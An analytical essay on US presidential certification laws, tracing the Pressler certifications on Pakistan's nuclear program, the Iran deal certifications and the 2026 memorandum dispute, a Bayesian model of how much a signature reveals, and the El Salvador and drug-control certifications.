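On January 15, 1988, Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and waived it at the same time. The law allowed a waiver if he certified that ending aid would seriously harm nonproliferation goals or "otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security". Under the U.S. Code, he had to send Congress his specific reasons, and Congress could overturn the waiver by passing a joint resolution within 30 days.

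Reagan could therefore accept the facts of the Pervez case and keep the aid. AFP reported that he "exempted" Pakistan from the Pressler amendment, but he had no power to do that. To continue military and economic aid, he had to find that Pakistan did not possess a device. The pressure to continue aid, which he could satisfy with a waiver in January, had therefore fallen on a factual judgment in December.

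An official who dreads the consequences of a "yes" can avoid it without lying, by asking for more evidence, preferring the narrower definition or deciding that a doubtful component does not work. Each of these choices may be reasonable on its own. The amendment was meant to prevent this by requiring a positive statement, which a President in doubt would withhold. But incomplete intelligence also let him sign, because, as the historian in Dawn notes, he could always say later that he had used his best judgment on what was available.

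Waivers can let a violation go almost unpunished. After the Pervez affair, Pakistan's government had to do little more than promise to tighten its procurement rules. In December 1987 Wulf proposed a middle course, withholding particular deliveries, such as AWACS radar aircraft, until Pakistan reduced its enrichment. An unidentified reader of his memo wrote "NO" beside that paragraph. A smaller penalty might have been easier to impose and therefore more credible to Pakistan.

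### What Richard Barlow alleged and what reviewers found

Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst whose work on Pakistan's nuclear purchasing supplied information for the Pressler certifications, believed that officials were misleading Congress. The Senate asked the US Court of Federal Claims to examine how the government had treated him. According to hearing officer Bruggink's report in that case, *Barlow v. United States*, the CIA's director was responsible for assembling the intelligence for the certifications, and the recommendation went to the President through the Secretary of State.

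On July 22, 1987, the day of Leach's remark, Barlow attended a top-secret briefing for another House subcommittee by David Einsel, a retired general who for about two years gave Congress all its intelligence briefings on Pakistan and the two amendments. Barlow openly contradicted him. An earlier U.S. Court of Federal Claims opinion in the same case, *Barlow v. United States*, describes the disputed statement as a claim that investigators were looking at only two cases of Pakistani nuclear procurement.

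Bruggink found it safe to assume that Einsel's testimony was "materially incorrect". The government did not try to defend the testimony at trial, and a CIA supervisor who had been in the room believed the error was not accidental. The CIA later corrected it in writing. This evidence supports Barlow on an important point, but the error concerned smuggling cases and did not show that Pakistan had a device.

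A briefing on July 12, 1989, was less clear-cut. Barlow, by then at the Defense Department, was not present but came to suspect that a CIA witness had misled the subcommittee. Bruggink concluded that the witness had told the truth but was tightly restricted in what could be disclosed. Some of the information belonged to other agencies and could not be shared without their permission, and some was too closely held even for the cleared members present. Solarz, who chaired the subcommittee, knew more than his colleagues because he also sat on the Intelligence Committee, so he asked questions that the witness was not allowed to answer in front of them, and the witness's hesitant replies sounded evasive.

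That finding weakens the case for relying on secret briefings to make up for a one-line certification. Even with an honest witness, members could leave with an incomplete picture and no way to tell what was missing. Bruggink himself could not read the transcript, because the government withheld it from the court as too sensitive.

In August 1989 or soon after, Barlow's supervisor proposed to dismiss him, and the department suspended his high-level clearances. Barlow called this a reprisal. A joint investigation by inspectors general concluded that it was not, but GAO's *Inspectors General* (1997), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that the investigators' report and files did not fully support this. Bruggink later held that Barlow had suffered no injustice. He gave much weight to Barlow's bad relations with his supervisor, who had considered removing him months before the July briefing.

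Outside groups have drawn stronger conclusions. FAS says that Barlow's allegations of smuggling and official concealment were ultimately corroborated. Ploughshares' *U.S. allowed Pakistan to acquire nuclear technology without informing Congress* reports that the director of another watchdog group told Congress that Barlow had learned that top officials were letting Pakistan "manufacture and possess" nuclear weapons. If officials knew that Pakistan possessed weapons while Reagan and Bush were certifying the opposite, the certifications were false. The reviews of Barlow's treatment do not establish that. The court examined his proposed dismissal and his clearances, and the judgment that Einsel misinformed Congress about smuggling is not a finding that Pakistan had a bomb.

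### Bush signs in 1989 and stops in 1990

Bush's certification of October 5, 1989, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1989), repeats the two tests in the words of the law in a single sentence, followed by an instruction to publish it. It does not give reasons, describe the evidence or define "possess", so a reader could not tell whether Bush thought Pakistan was years from a bomb or one component short.

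A year later, President Bush did not sign the certification, so the ban applied from the start of the new fiscal year on October 1, 1990, until he certified again. Congress later used that date in law to separate Pakistan's old arms contracts from new ones.

The clearest account of what prevented a new certification comes from a British diplomatic record of a later visit to Islamabad by a US official named Bartholomew. *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), a summary of that record, lists three American conditions. Pakistan had to stop producing highly enriched uranium, stop turning it into metal, and destroy its existing bomb cores and other components. The Pakistanis said they had met the first two conditions but could not destroy the cores because of domestic politics.

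Bartholomew replied that the President could not possibly sign while Pakistan still had cores. This fits well with the State Department lawyers' reading, under which Pakistan possessed a device if it had the cores and the other essential parts, even if they were unassembled. Stopping production would not change that. Bush's refusal therefore rested on a fact about Pakistan, unlike Trump's refusal on Iran in 2017.

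Pakistan later confirmed much of this in public. Its Foreign Secretary said the country had cores and could assemble at least one device, and that it had frozen production the year before, according to *Pages 229-230 from FCO 177-540* (2023). He added that Pakistan would meet the American condition only if India took a similar step. His admission supports the refusal to certify, but it does not show that Bush was wrong to certify in 1989, because he did not say when Pakistan made the cores.

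Many Pakistanis believe that the United States applied the law only once it no longer needed Pakistan. The timing lends this some support. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, so cutting off aid in 1990 harmed US interests far less than it would have in 1987. Wulf had warned in December 1987 that the relationship would probably not survive the end of the war unless Pakistan showed nuclear restraint.

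But Bush certified in October 1989, almost eight months after the Soviet withdrawal. If the war had been the only reason to certify, he could have refused then. The United States was still backing the guerrillas against the government Moscow had left in Kabul, so the motive had weakened but not disappeared. The AFP report says Washington stopped aid after concluding that Pakistan was developing nuclear weapons. Washington had believed that for years, and the legal test was whether Pakistan had a nuclear device, not whether it was developing one.

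Knowing when Pakistan made its first cores would help to settle the question. If it made them after October 1989, Bush could have applied the same standard in both years and reached opposite answers because the facts had changed. If it already had them by then, along with the other components, he either lacked the intelligence in 1989 or accepted a looser reading of the standard that he later dropped. The intelligence assessments behind the two decisions would show which of these happened. Without them, the most likely explanation is that the United States got better evidence of cores at about the same time as it came to have less to lose by acting on it.

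The historian in Dawn makes the more serious claim that American officials told Pakistan, before the law passed, that the certifications would be issued for as long as the aid package lasted. The article says there is evidence for this but does not identify it. If so, the officials promised a factual finding years before anyone could know the facts. The historian says Pakistan was also warned that the aid would eventually be cut off.

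### The F-16s and the loosening of the law

Pakistan could not collect the F-16s and other arms it had ordered, and its contracts required it to pay the United States to store them.

Congress began to relax the condition in February 1996. It exempted economic aid, as well as military aid for fighting drugs and terrorism, peacekeeping and training. Pakistan could receive most equipment contracted for before October 1990, and the President could waive the country's storage costs, but Congress kept the ban on the F-16s. It did not change the test of possession, so the President still had to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device before approving new military aid outside the exceptions.

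Pakistan exploded a nuclear device on May 28, 1998, and two days later President Clinton imposed sanctions under a law other than the Pressler amendment. After the test, no President could credibly have made the Pressler certification that Pakistan had no such device. In October 1998 Congress passed a one-year waiver of some sanctions on India and Pakistan. A year later it gave the President lasting authority to waive several restrictions, including the Pressler condition. That authority lapses for either country if that country tests again.

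A waiver allowed a President to arm Pakistan without stating whether it had a nuclear device. President George W. Bush used the new authority on September 22, 2001, after the September 11 attacks, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan.

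## The 90-day certifications on the Iran nuclear deal

In October 2017, President Trump refused to certify Iran, although international inspectors and his own officials had found that it was keeping the 2015 nuclear deal. The law allowed this because one of its four conditions for certification is a policy judgment. By contrast, presidents had certified Pakistan while intelligence reports described a growing weapons program.

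### The deal and the review act

Iran concluded the deal on July 14, 2015, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear program, such as a 3.67 percent ceiling on uranium enrichment, in exchange for sanctions relief. According to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026), Iran shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of its only reactor capable of making weapons-grade plutonium. The IAEA verified these steps in January 2016, and the United States and the European Union then suspended their nuclear-related sanctions.

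Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act two months before the deal, when the negotiators could not be sure of reaching one. The act received 98 votes in the Senate and 400 in the House, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper. President Obama intended to make the deal as a political commitment, without asking the Senate for its consent, and the act gave Congress a period to review and reject it. Congress failed to vote the deal down that summer, but the 90-day certifications then gave it a regular occasion to reconsider the deal.

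### What the President has to certify

Some of the four conditions in the 90-day certification depend on facts about Iran much more than others.

| Condition | Fact or policy? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iran is verifiably and fully implementing the deal | Fact | Inspectors' measurements |
| Iran has committed no material breach, or has cured it | Mostly fact, though someone must judge what is "material" | Inspectors' measurements, read against the purpose of the deal |
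| Iran has taken no action, including covert action, that could significantly advance a weapons program | Fact, with a judgment about "significantly" | Intelligence as well as inspections |
| Sanctions relief is appropriate and proportionate to Iran's steps, and vital to US national security | Policy | The President's own view of the bargain |

Even the factual conditions leave some room for judgment. Under the act, a breach is material if it benefits Iran's nuclear program, shortens the time Iran needs to get a weapon or undermines the purpose of the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Compliance Certification and Why It Matters*. Any lesser breach is only "noncompliance", but it would still seem to violate the condition that Iran fully implement the deal. When Iran held too much heavy water in 2016, a strict President could have said that it was not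 "fully" implementing the deal. By August 2017 the stock was down to 111 metric tons, well under the limit, so it gave Trump no reason to refuse certification that October.

The Arms Control Association points out that the condition on sanctions relief has no basis in the deal. Iran could do little to satisfy the condition because it had already taken the steps it had promised. If a President thought those steps didn't justify the sanctions relief, Iran could change his mind only by giving up more than it had agreed to.

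Because the certification covers all four conditions, the President can sign only if every one of them holds.

| Situation | Full implementation | No uncured material breach | No advance toward a weapon | Relief proportionate and vital | Can he certify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran complies and the President supports the deal | Met | Met | Met | Met | Yes |
| Iran holds slightly too much heavy water | Not met | Met | Met | Met | No, on a strict reading |
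| Iran works secretly on a warhead | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | No |
| Iran complies, but the President thinks the relief too generous | Met | Met | Met | Not met | No |

Each of the four conditions is either met or unmet, which gives 16 combinations on paper, though a few cannot occur because a country in uncured material breach is also not fully implementing the deal. Only one combination permits certification, and a refusal is consistent with all the others. Someone who learns only that the President refused cannot tell whether Iran was secretly building a warhead or the President thought the sanctions relief was out of proportion to Iran's nuclear concessions. According to the Arms Control Association, it is also unclear whether the act requires the President to give Congress any evidence for a refusal.

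In the last row, inspectors have confirmed that Iran is within every limit, and the intelligence agencies have found no secret weapons work. But the President believes the limits expire too soon to justify the sanctions relief Iran is getting. He cannot truthfully certify that the relief is proportionate, so his refusal to sign is lawful. The refusal gives Congress the same chance to restore sanctions as if Iran had been working on a warhead.

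### Two certifications and a refusal

The Trump administration issued the certification on April 18 and July 17, 2017. The second time, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, Secretary of State Rex Tillerson and the national security adviser, H.R. McMaster, reportedly had to talk the President into it (Davenport 2017, *Trump Signals Iran Deal Showdown*). On July 25, Trump told the Wall Street Journal that he would be surprised if he could certify again in October. "If it was up to me," he said, he would have found Iran noncompliant "180 days ago".

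The date 180 days before the interview was January 26, in his first week in office, but he was probably just thinking of the two 90-day periods that had passed. Either way, he gave his view on the October certification before the evidence for it existed, and his complaint was about Iran's compliance, not about what the United States gave up in the deal.

The evidence, however, indicated that Iran was complying. Federica Mogherini, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said in July that six IAEA reports had confirmed that Iran was meeting its commitments. On July 18, General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that on the evidence presented to the intelligence agencies, "it appears that Iran is in compliance". An IAEA report issued on August 31 again documented compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service.

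Selva spoke only of what the agencies had been shown, and the IAEA had not said whether it had asked to visit any Iranian military site under the deal, so the agencies and the IAEA could in principle have missed a covert program. But nobody in the administration published evidence of one, and in July Tillerson had certified that Iran had taken no such covert action.

In his letter to Congress on October 13, Tillerson relied only on the proportionality condition, so he did not need to dispute the inspectors' findings. But in his speech the same day, Trump also said that Iran had violated some of the deal's nuclear provisions and was not living up to its "spirit". The Congressional Research Service noted that these claims contradicted statements by the IAEA, the other parties to the deal and the US government. Someone who heard the speech could easily have concluded that Trump was refusing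 to certify because Iran had cheated.

It is also unclear what had changed since July. The terms of the deal were the same, the inspectors had found nothing new against Iran, and the July certification had also required the administration to vouch for proportionality. Given what Trump said in the July interview, he probably never believed that certification, and his advisers had persuaded him to let it go out. If so, it was less candid than the October decision, at least on proportionality. He may instead have become convinced after July that the deal was a bad one, following a six-month review of Iran policy that ended in October, but this is less likely.

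### The 60-day window

A refusal to certify opens a period of 60 calendar days in which Congress can take up a bill to restore sanctions under special rules. Only the majority and minority leaders, or in the Senate someone they name, can introduce one. The bill can restore all or some of the suspended sanctions, but cannot add new ones. If a committee has not reported it after 10 legislative days in the House or 10 session days in the Senate, it goes to the floor, where nobody can amend it. The House debates it for up to two hours and the Senate for up to ten.

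A bill under the act differs from other bills mainly in the Senate, where it needs only a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. The President can still veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds in both houses to override him. But if the bill became law, the President could not waive the sanctions it restored.

The President can also open the window by reporting that Iran has committed a material breach. He has 10 days after receiving credible information to notify Congress, then 30 days to report whether the breach is material and whether Iran has cured it. The Congressional Research Service thought other governments would immediately ask whether the IAEA's findings supported such a report. It also thought the report could concern only Iran's nuclear commitments, not its missiles or support for armed groups. Trump opened the same window by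 refusing to certify on proportionality, which did not require him to prove a breach.

Trump didn't need Congress to restore sanctions. The relief depended on waivers that he had to renew every few months, and he could have ended much of it by letting the next ones lapse in mid-January 2018. Instead, ten days after the refusal, a US ambassador told a United Nations meeting that the United States would "continue to meet its commitments". The administration was still granting relief that it had just declined to call proportionate. This makes sense if the refusal was meant as leverage. Trump wanted Congress to amend the act and the allies to address Iran's missiles and the expiry of the nuclear limits, and he threatened to end the deal if they did not.

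Congress did not restore the sanctions during the window, which ran until mid-December. The United States remained in the deal until May 2018, when Trump withdrew and restored the sanctions on his own authority. Just Security describes Iran's compliance up to that point as verified. The certification requirement had given Trump a formal occasion to attack the deal, but he could have withdrawn without it, and signing a certification every 90 days would not have prevented him from withdrawing.

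### Was the refusal justified?

Trump defended his refusal to certify by arguing that the deal had relieved Iran of intense economic pressure just when sanctions were working, and that Iran could "sprint" toward a weapon once the limits expired. Inspectors can confirm that Iran is keeping to its limits this year, but they cannot determine whether the limits last long enough. Congress had also expressly asked the President to judge whether the sanctions relief was proportionate, so a President who thought it excessive could not honestly certify.

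Arms control groups based their arguments mostly on the consequences. The Arms Control Association warned that if the United States restored sanctions while Iran was complying, it would itself break the deal, take the blame for the collapse and perhaps free Iran's nuclear program from all limits. It also thought Trump's July remarks had made any later accusation against Iran less credible. A European official told Davenport that refusing to certify over anything less than significant nonperformance would be "foolhardy", since the parties had a joint commission for settling disputes. CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, urged Congress to keep the waivers in place as long as Iran abided by the deal.

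The critics had a stronger case against the withdrawal than against the refusal to certify. The deal remained in force for almost seven months after the refusal, and Iran kept to it. After the withdrawal, Iran enriched uranium far above the 3.67 percent ceiling and later accumulated the stock of 60 percent material described in the 2025 compliance report. The charge of bad faith also fits Trump's claims about violations better than it fits the reason Tillerson gave. The expiry dates had been in the deal since 2015, and a President could have honestly objected to them on his first day.

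But the condition also lets a new President refuse to certify because of an objection as old as the deal, without any new evidence, and the refusal then looks to the public like a finding about Iran. Congress could have avoided this by asking for two signed statements, one on Iran's conduct and one on whether the deal still served American interests. Trump could then have refused to sign the second in October 2017, but he would have had to certify the first or explain what Iran had done.

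### The reports that fell behind

The act's separate 180-day reports describe Iran's conduct and do not require a yes-or-no judgment, so they could have given Congress much information that the certification left out. The three House chairmen who challenged the State Department's compliance report in May 2019 said the 180-day reports were overdue.

The United States had by then been out of the deal for a year. An administration could argue that it had no agreement left to report on. That is plausible for the 90-day certification, since there was no longer any sanctions relief under the deal to certify as proportionate. The argument is weaker for the reports, because Congress needed to know what Iran was doing at least as much after the withdrawal as before. But a late report, unlike a missing certification, does not start a period for considering sanctions bills, so the chairmen could do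 little beyond asking for it.

### The act in the negotiations of 2025 and 2026

When the Trump administration negotiated with Iran again in 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had championed the act as a senator, acknowledged that it applied. He cited the act in May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group critical of concessions to Iran. In testimony that year, he said that Congress "has a right to weigh in on any deal". The United States struck Iran in June 2025, before there was a deal for Congress to review. On June 3, 2026, Rubio told a House committee that the administration would comply with the act once it reached a deal, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

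Eleven days later, Trump announced a memorandum of understanding to end the war that had begun in February. He signed it on June 17, and the White House gave Congress the text the next day, according to The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026). The memorandum opened 60 days of talks on Iran's nuclear program, during which Iran would leave the program as it was. The United States would immediately issue waivers for Iranian oil exports.

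The act requires the President to send Congress the text of any new agreement within five days of reaching it, along with any side agreements and the Secretary of State's assessment of whether the United States can verify Iranian compliance. He must also certify, separately from the 90-day certification, that the agreement meets American nonproliferation objectives, does not jeopardize the country's security and ensures that Iran will not use its permitted nuclear work for weapons. Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, wrote in International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* that the administration had evidently sent none of the documents that must accompany the text. He also noted that Vice President JD Vance had spoken of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them only oral.

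Trump would have had a hard time signing the certification. *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable*, published by JINSA, an advocacy group that opposed the memorandum, argued from a leaked text that no one could certify the memorandum in good faith because it set up no means of verification. In the final text, Kittrie found only a vague reference to IAEA supervision when Iran dilutes its enriched uranium. He supposed that a certification would have to present the memorandum as a step toward a final agreement that met the test.

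Trump refused to certify in 2017 and accepted the legal consequence, but in 2026 his administration said it did not have to certify. The dispute was about the meaning of "agreement", much as the dispute over the Pakistan certifications had been about the meaning of "possess". Republican leaders were moving toward the view that the memorandum was an agreement to negotiate, not a nuclear deal, according to Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress — for now* (2026). Before the text was public, Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat who said he had helped write the act, thought the answer depended on whether the text included any "nuclear elements".

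Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School pointed out in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* that the text committed Iran not to develop nuclear weapons and to freeze its program at once, not in some later deal. The act also defines an agreement as one "related to the nuclear program of Iran", whatever its form and whether or not it is binding. The administration could argue that the act covered only the 2015 deal, but Goldsmith noted that the act's main duties are written in general terms. It could also argue that the act interferes with the President's power over diplomacy, but he knew of no Supreme Court decision that lets a President ignore a sanctions law's conditions because he is negotiating.

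The Justice Department evidently found some argument persuasive. According to Semafor, Vance said a legal memo had left officials "quite confident" that they could lift sanctions temporarily without going to Congress. But the administration apparently showed the memo to neither Congress nor the public, so critics had to guess at its reasoning.

On June 22 the Treasury issued a license for Iranian oil sales. FDD's *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026), which Kittrie co-wrote, estimated that the license freed stranded oil worth $8 billion to $9 billion. The Treasury revoked the license on July 7 and allowed 10 days to wind up business, according to WilmerHale's *New Iran Authorization Implements Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). If the act applied, the license was issued four days into the 30-day review period, when the President had no power to grant sanctions relief,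 and ended before that period did.

Nobody was well placed to stop the President. Jonas and Davidson (2022) had already listed the uncertain meaning of "agreement" and the lack of recourse against a "lawless executive" among the act's failures. To block the memorandum, opponents needed two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, and the President's party controlled both. Goldsmith doubted that members of Congress could sue, since the act does not authorize lawsuits, and thought a competing business would struggle to show the waivers had harmed it. Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) reported that senators of both parties insisted on their right of review, but the act leaves it to the President to start a review.

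Just Security agreed that the act covered the memorandum but drew the opposite lesson to JINSA's. It argued that Congress should repeal the act, or at least allow relief during the review, because the President could obey it only by delaying the sanctions relief that was part of the terms for ending a war. This is a serious objection to the waiting period, but a weaker one to the certification and the verification assessment, which Trump could have sent to Congress without holding up the ceasefire if he and Rubio were willing to sign them.

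*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reported that fighting had flared up again by the summer despite the memorandum. In November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the memorandum was no longer in effect because the United States had violated a key provision, according to *Araghchi*, a report from the partisan outlet Al-Ahed News. Pakistan, which had mediated, was still trying to restart the talks that month, according to EconoTimes' *Pakistan Says It Will Continue Efforts to Restart U.S.-Iran Talks* (2026).

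## How much a certification tells someone who cannot see the evidence

Someone who cannot see the evidence behind a certification can still ask whether the official would have signed it even if it were false. If he would have signed either way, his signature is no evidence that the certification is true. The less likely he is to sign a false certification, compared with a true one, the stronger the evidence his signature provides.

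### The calculation

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to calculate how much a certification tells someone who cannot see the evidence behind it. The numbers below only illustrate the rule and do not estimate any real official's behavior.

Suppose certifications are due in 200 cases, and the condition holds in exactly half of them. A reader who knows nothing else should give each case a 50 percent chance. One official, who fears the penalty, signs in all 100 cases where the condition holds and in 90 of the 100 where it fails. The condition holds in 100 of the 190 cases he signs, so a reader who sees his signature should raise the chance to only about 53 percent. A stricter official also signs in all 100 cases where the condition holds, but in only 10 where it fails. The condition holds in 100 of the 110 cases he signs, so a reader who sees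 his signature should raise the chance to about 91 percent.

In general,

belief after a signature = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the reader's belief beforehand that the condition holds, h is the chance that the official signs when it holds, and f is the chance that he signs when it fails. For the official who dreads the penalty, this gives 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.53.

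Refusals to certify work the same way. Suppose an official opposes the policy that his certification would continue. He refuses in 80 of the 100 cases where the condition is met and in all 100 where it is not. The condition is unmet in 100 of his 180 refusals, so a refusal raises the reader's estimate of the probability of failure from 50 percent to only about 56 percent.

| The official | Signs when the condition holds | Signs when it fails | Belief that it holds, after a signature | Belief that it fails, after a refusal |
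|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreads the penalty | 100% | 90% | 53% | 100% |
| Is strict | 100% | 10% | 91% | 100% |
| Opposes the policy | 20% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Signs regardless | 100% | 100% | 50% | He never refuses |

An official's decision is most informative when it goes against what he wants. President Bush's refusal to certify Pakistan in 1990 was therefore better evidence about its weapons than the earlier certifications were. President Trump's refusal on Iran in 2017 was poor evidence of a breach because he wanted to refuse. The figures of 100 percent assume that an official never errs against his own preference, which is unrealistic. Bush also had less to lose by refusing in 1990 than in earlier years, so his refusal was somewhat weaker evidence than the table's figure implies.

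An honest official can still sign false statements. If the intelligence agencies would miss nine out of ten hidden weapons programs, an honest official would sign in about 90 percent of cases where such a program existed. His signature would then be no more informative than that of the official who fears the penalty. Better intelligence would make the honest official's signature more informative but might not improve the other official's.

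The result also depends on the reader's starting belief. If he starts with only a 20 percent chance that the condition is met, the strict official's signature raises it to 71 percent, and that of the official who dreads the penalty raises it to 22 percent.

Nobody outside the government knows f. A supporter of the President might put it at 10 percent and a critic at 90 percent. If both initially give the certified claim an even chance of being true, the same letter raises the supporter's estimate to 91 percent and the critic's to 53 percent. A certification therefore persuades mainly people who already trust the signer. Everyone else has to estimate f from what the signer stood to lose, how often officials in his position have signed, and whether later evidence supported their certifications. Three other duties imposed by Congress provide some of this evidence.

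### Human rights in El Salvador, 1982 to 1983

In 1981 the Reagan administration was arming El Salvador's government against leftist guerrillas, while the government's soldiers and allied death squads were killing civilians. Opponents in Congress could not end the aid. Representative Gerry Studds and several colleagues settled for a compromise that required the President to certify progress on human rights, according to Moakley and El Salvador's *Origins of Moakley's Involvement*, an online exhibit about one of the aid's opponents in Congress.

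In a law of December 29, 1981, the U.S. Congress (1981) gave the President 30 days to make the certification and required a new one every 180 days. He had to certify that El Salvador's government:

- was making "a concerted and significant effort" to comply with internationally recognized human rights
- was achieving "substantial control" over its armed forces, so as to end their indiscriminate torture and murder of Salvadorans
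- was making continued progress on economic and political reforms, including land reform
- was committed to early free elections and had tried in good faith to begin talks with political factions that wanted a settlement

Unlike the Pressler amendment, this law required the President to discuss his justification for each point "fully and completely." If he did not certify, he had to suspend military aid and arms deliveries at once and withdraw American military trainers. The section gave him no waiver. Time's *As the guerrilla war drags on, a propaganda battle erupts* reported that $26 million in military aid was at stake in 1982.

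Reagan made the first certification on January 28, 1982, the last day the law allowed. The day before, the New York Times and the Washington Post had reported a massacre in the village of El Mozote, according to International Policy Digest's *The Long-Game*. Eleven years later, a panel appointed by the Secretary of State found that a US-trained battalion had killed more than 500 civilians there in December 1981. The panel also found that embassy officials had downplayed the evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Thomas Enders, the assistant secretary of state responsible for Latin America, had gone further, telling Congress there was "no evidence to confirm" the massacre. The panel listed "the failure to get the truth" about El Mozote among the government's mistakes, though it praised the embassy's human rights reporting in general.

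The massacre bore directly on the condition about the armed forces. If commanders had ordered the killings, the government was not using its control to end murder by soldiers, and if they had not, it lacked control over one of its own battalions. But the President had to certify only that the government "is achieving" control, and could argue that an army with a terrible record was improving. On the day of one certification, Enders said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *El Salvador Certification III* that the administration had certified "sufficient progress" under the headings Congress had set. None of the four conditions contains the word "sufficient", and by adding it he made the administration the judge of how much progress was enough.

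Reagan certified all four times a certification was due, in January and July of 1982 and 1983. If each decision had been independent and f had been 90 percent every time, the four signatures would have raised a 50 percent belief to about 60 percent. But the decisions were hardly independent, because the administration had the same strong reason to sign each time. If that reason determined each decision, the later signatures added almost no evidence beyond the first.

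According to *El Salvador*, a CRS brief (Storrs 1983), some members of Congress believed the administration would continue to certify "regardless of the actual situation", even if Congress made the criteria stricter. That amounts to setting f at 100 percent in the calculation. Congress did add conditions about the murders of American citizens to the later certifications, and the House passed one of these additions by 416 votes to 2. Stricter wording helps only if the signer is less willing to falsely certify the new condition than the old one.

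The administration's supporters replied that El Salvador had made impressive progress under difficult circumstances, and they had some evidence. Storrs wrote that after the government set up a human rights commission in October 1982, civilian deaths from political violence declined significantly for a time, though disappearances continued at about the same rate. A President who certified an "effort" in 1983 may therefore have been right. But someone who wanted to know whether the army had stopped murdering civilians would have learned little from the certification, because the condition required only an effort.

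Death squad killings increased again in late 1983, and on November 25 the American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, gave a speech accusing the Salvadoran authorities of failing to crack down on them. Congress had just passed a bill to extend the certification requirement. On November 30, Reagan let the bill die by not signing it, a *pocket veto*. Secretary of State Shultz was then quoted as saying it would have been "very difficult" to make the certification due in January 1984.

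Shultz's remark is evidence against the critics' most cynical view, because it suggests there was something the administration would not sign. But Reagan avoided having to refuse by getting rid of the requirement. An outsider who counted only signatures and refusals would have found four signatures and no refusals, and would have missed that decision, which was the most informative of the period. Any certification record can look better than it should if the signer can get rid of the requirement when the honest answer becomes "no".

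Congress had meanwhile tried a different method in a spending measure that Reagan signed on November 14, 1983. It capped military aid at $64.8 million and withheld 30 percent, about $19 million, until Salvadoran authorities had brought the accused to trial for murdering four American churchwomen in 1980. Congress could see whether a trial had begun without relying on secret intelligence, and withholding only part of the aid did not threaten the whole war effort. The State Department panel later counted the first convictions of Salvadoran security personnel for such murders as a breakthrough. The embassy had also been pressing for prosecutions, so the withheld aid may not have been the only cause. The condition was also narrow, since El Salvador could satisfy it by trying a few men while the army went on killing villagers.

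A broader check came only after the war, in March 1993, when a United Nations truth commission published its findings on twelve years of violence. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1994* (1994) noted that 85 percent of the cases brought to the commission were attributed to state agents, paramilitaries or death squads allied with official forces, and 5 percent to the guerrillas. These figures cover the whole war and depend on who came forward, so they do not prove that any one certification was false, but they make it hard to believe that the government was close to ending murder by its own forces when Reagan signed.

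In 1984 the House voted 287 to 128 against requiring Congress to approve the President's certification before aid could be given, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 622*. Some members who complained about the certifications may have been content to leave the responsibility with the President.

### Drug control and the vital-interest waiver

By September 15 each year, the President sends Congress a list of the main drug-producing and drug-transit countries. He must identify any that "failed demonstrably" over the previous 12 months to make substantial efforts against the drug trade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Colombia's Antidrug Efforts and the "Failed Demonstrably" Designation* (2025), such a country loses most American aid for the next fiscal year, though not emergency, humanitarian or antidrug assistance. The President can waive the loss if he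 determines that the aid is "vital to the national interests of the United States".

Under this procedure, which Congress enacted in 2002, a country keeps its aid unless the President names it, whereas the Pressler amendment stopped aid unless he signed a certification. A President who wants to protect a drug-producing ally can therefore just not name it, rather than sign a doubtful statement. If he wants to criticize an ally without cutting its aid, he can name it and use the waiver.

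President Trump used the waiver for Colombia in September 2025. *Presidential Determination on Major Drug Transit or Major Illicit Drug Producing Countries* (Federal Register, 2025) named Afghanistan, Bolivia, Burma, Colombia and Venezuela as having failed demonstrably, and waived the penalty for all but Afghanistan. Colombia had not received this designation for nearly 30 years and had long been one of Washington's closest security partners in South America. Trump wrote that coca growing and cocaine production had reached record highs and that the government had missed even its own reduced targets for destroying the crop. The Congressional Research Service supports him, reporting that eradication fell 83 percent between 2022 and 2024.

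Without a waiver, Trump would have had to choose between leaving Colombia off the list and cutting much of the aid to a partner. The waiver probably made it easier to report an awkward finding, but it also let him accuse a government he disliked with fewer consequences. Trump wrote that the failure "rests solely with its political leadership", meaning President Gustavo Petro, and praised Colombia's security forces and local authorities. The statistics suggest that the finding had a factual basis, but they do not show whether Trump would have made it about a friendlier president with the same record.

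The treatment of China gives more reason for doubt. In the same document, Trump called China the world's largest source of the chemicals used to make illicit fentanyl. He accused it of subsidizing their export and of failing to stop Chinese companies from selling them to known criminal cartels. Yet he did not list China among the countries that had failed demonstrably. He may have thought the legal test did not fit, and he had already imposed a tariff on China over the same conduct. Still, someone who read only the list could have assumed Washington was reasonably satisfied with China's efforts.

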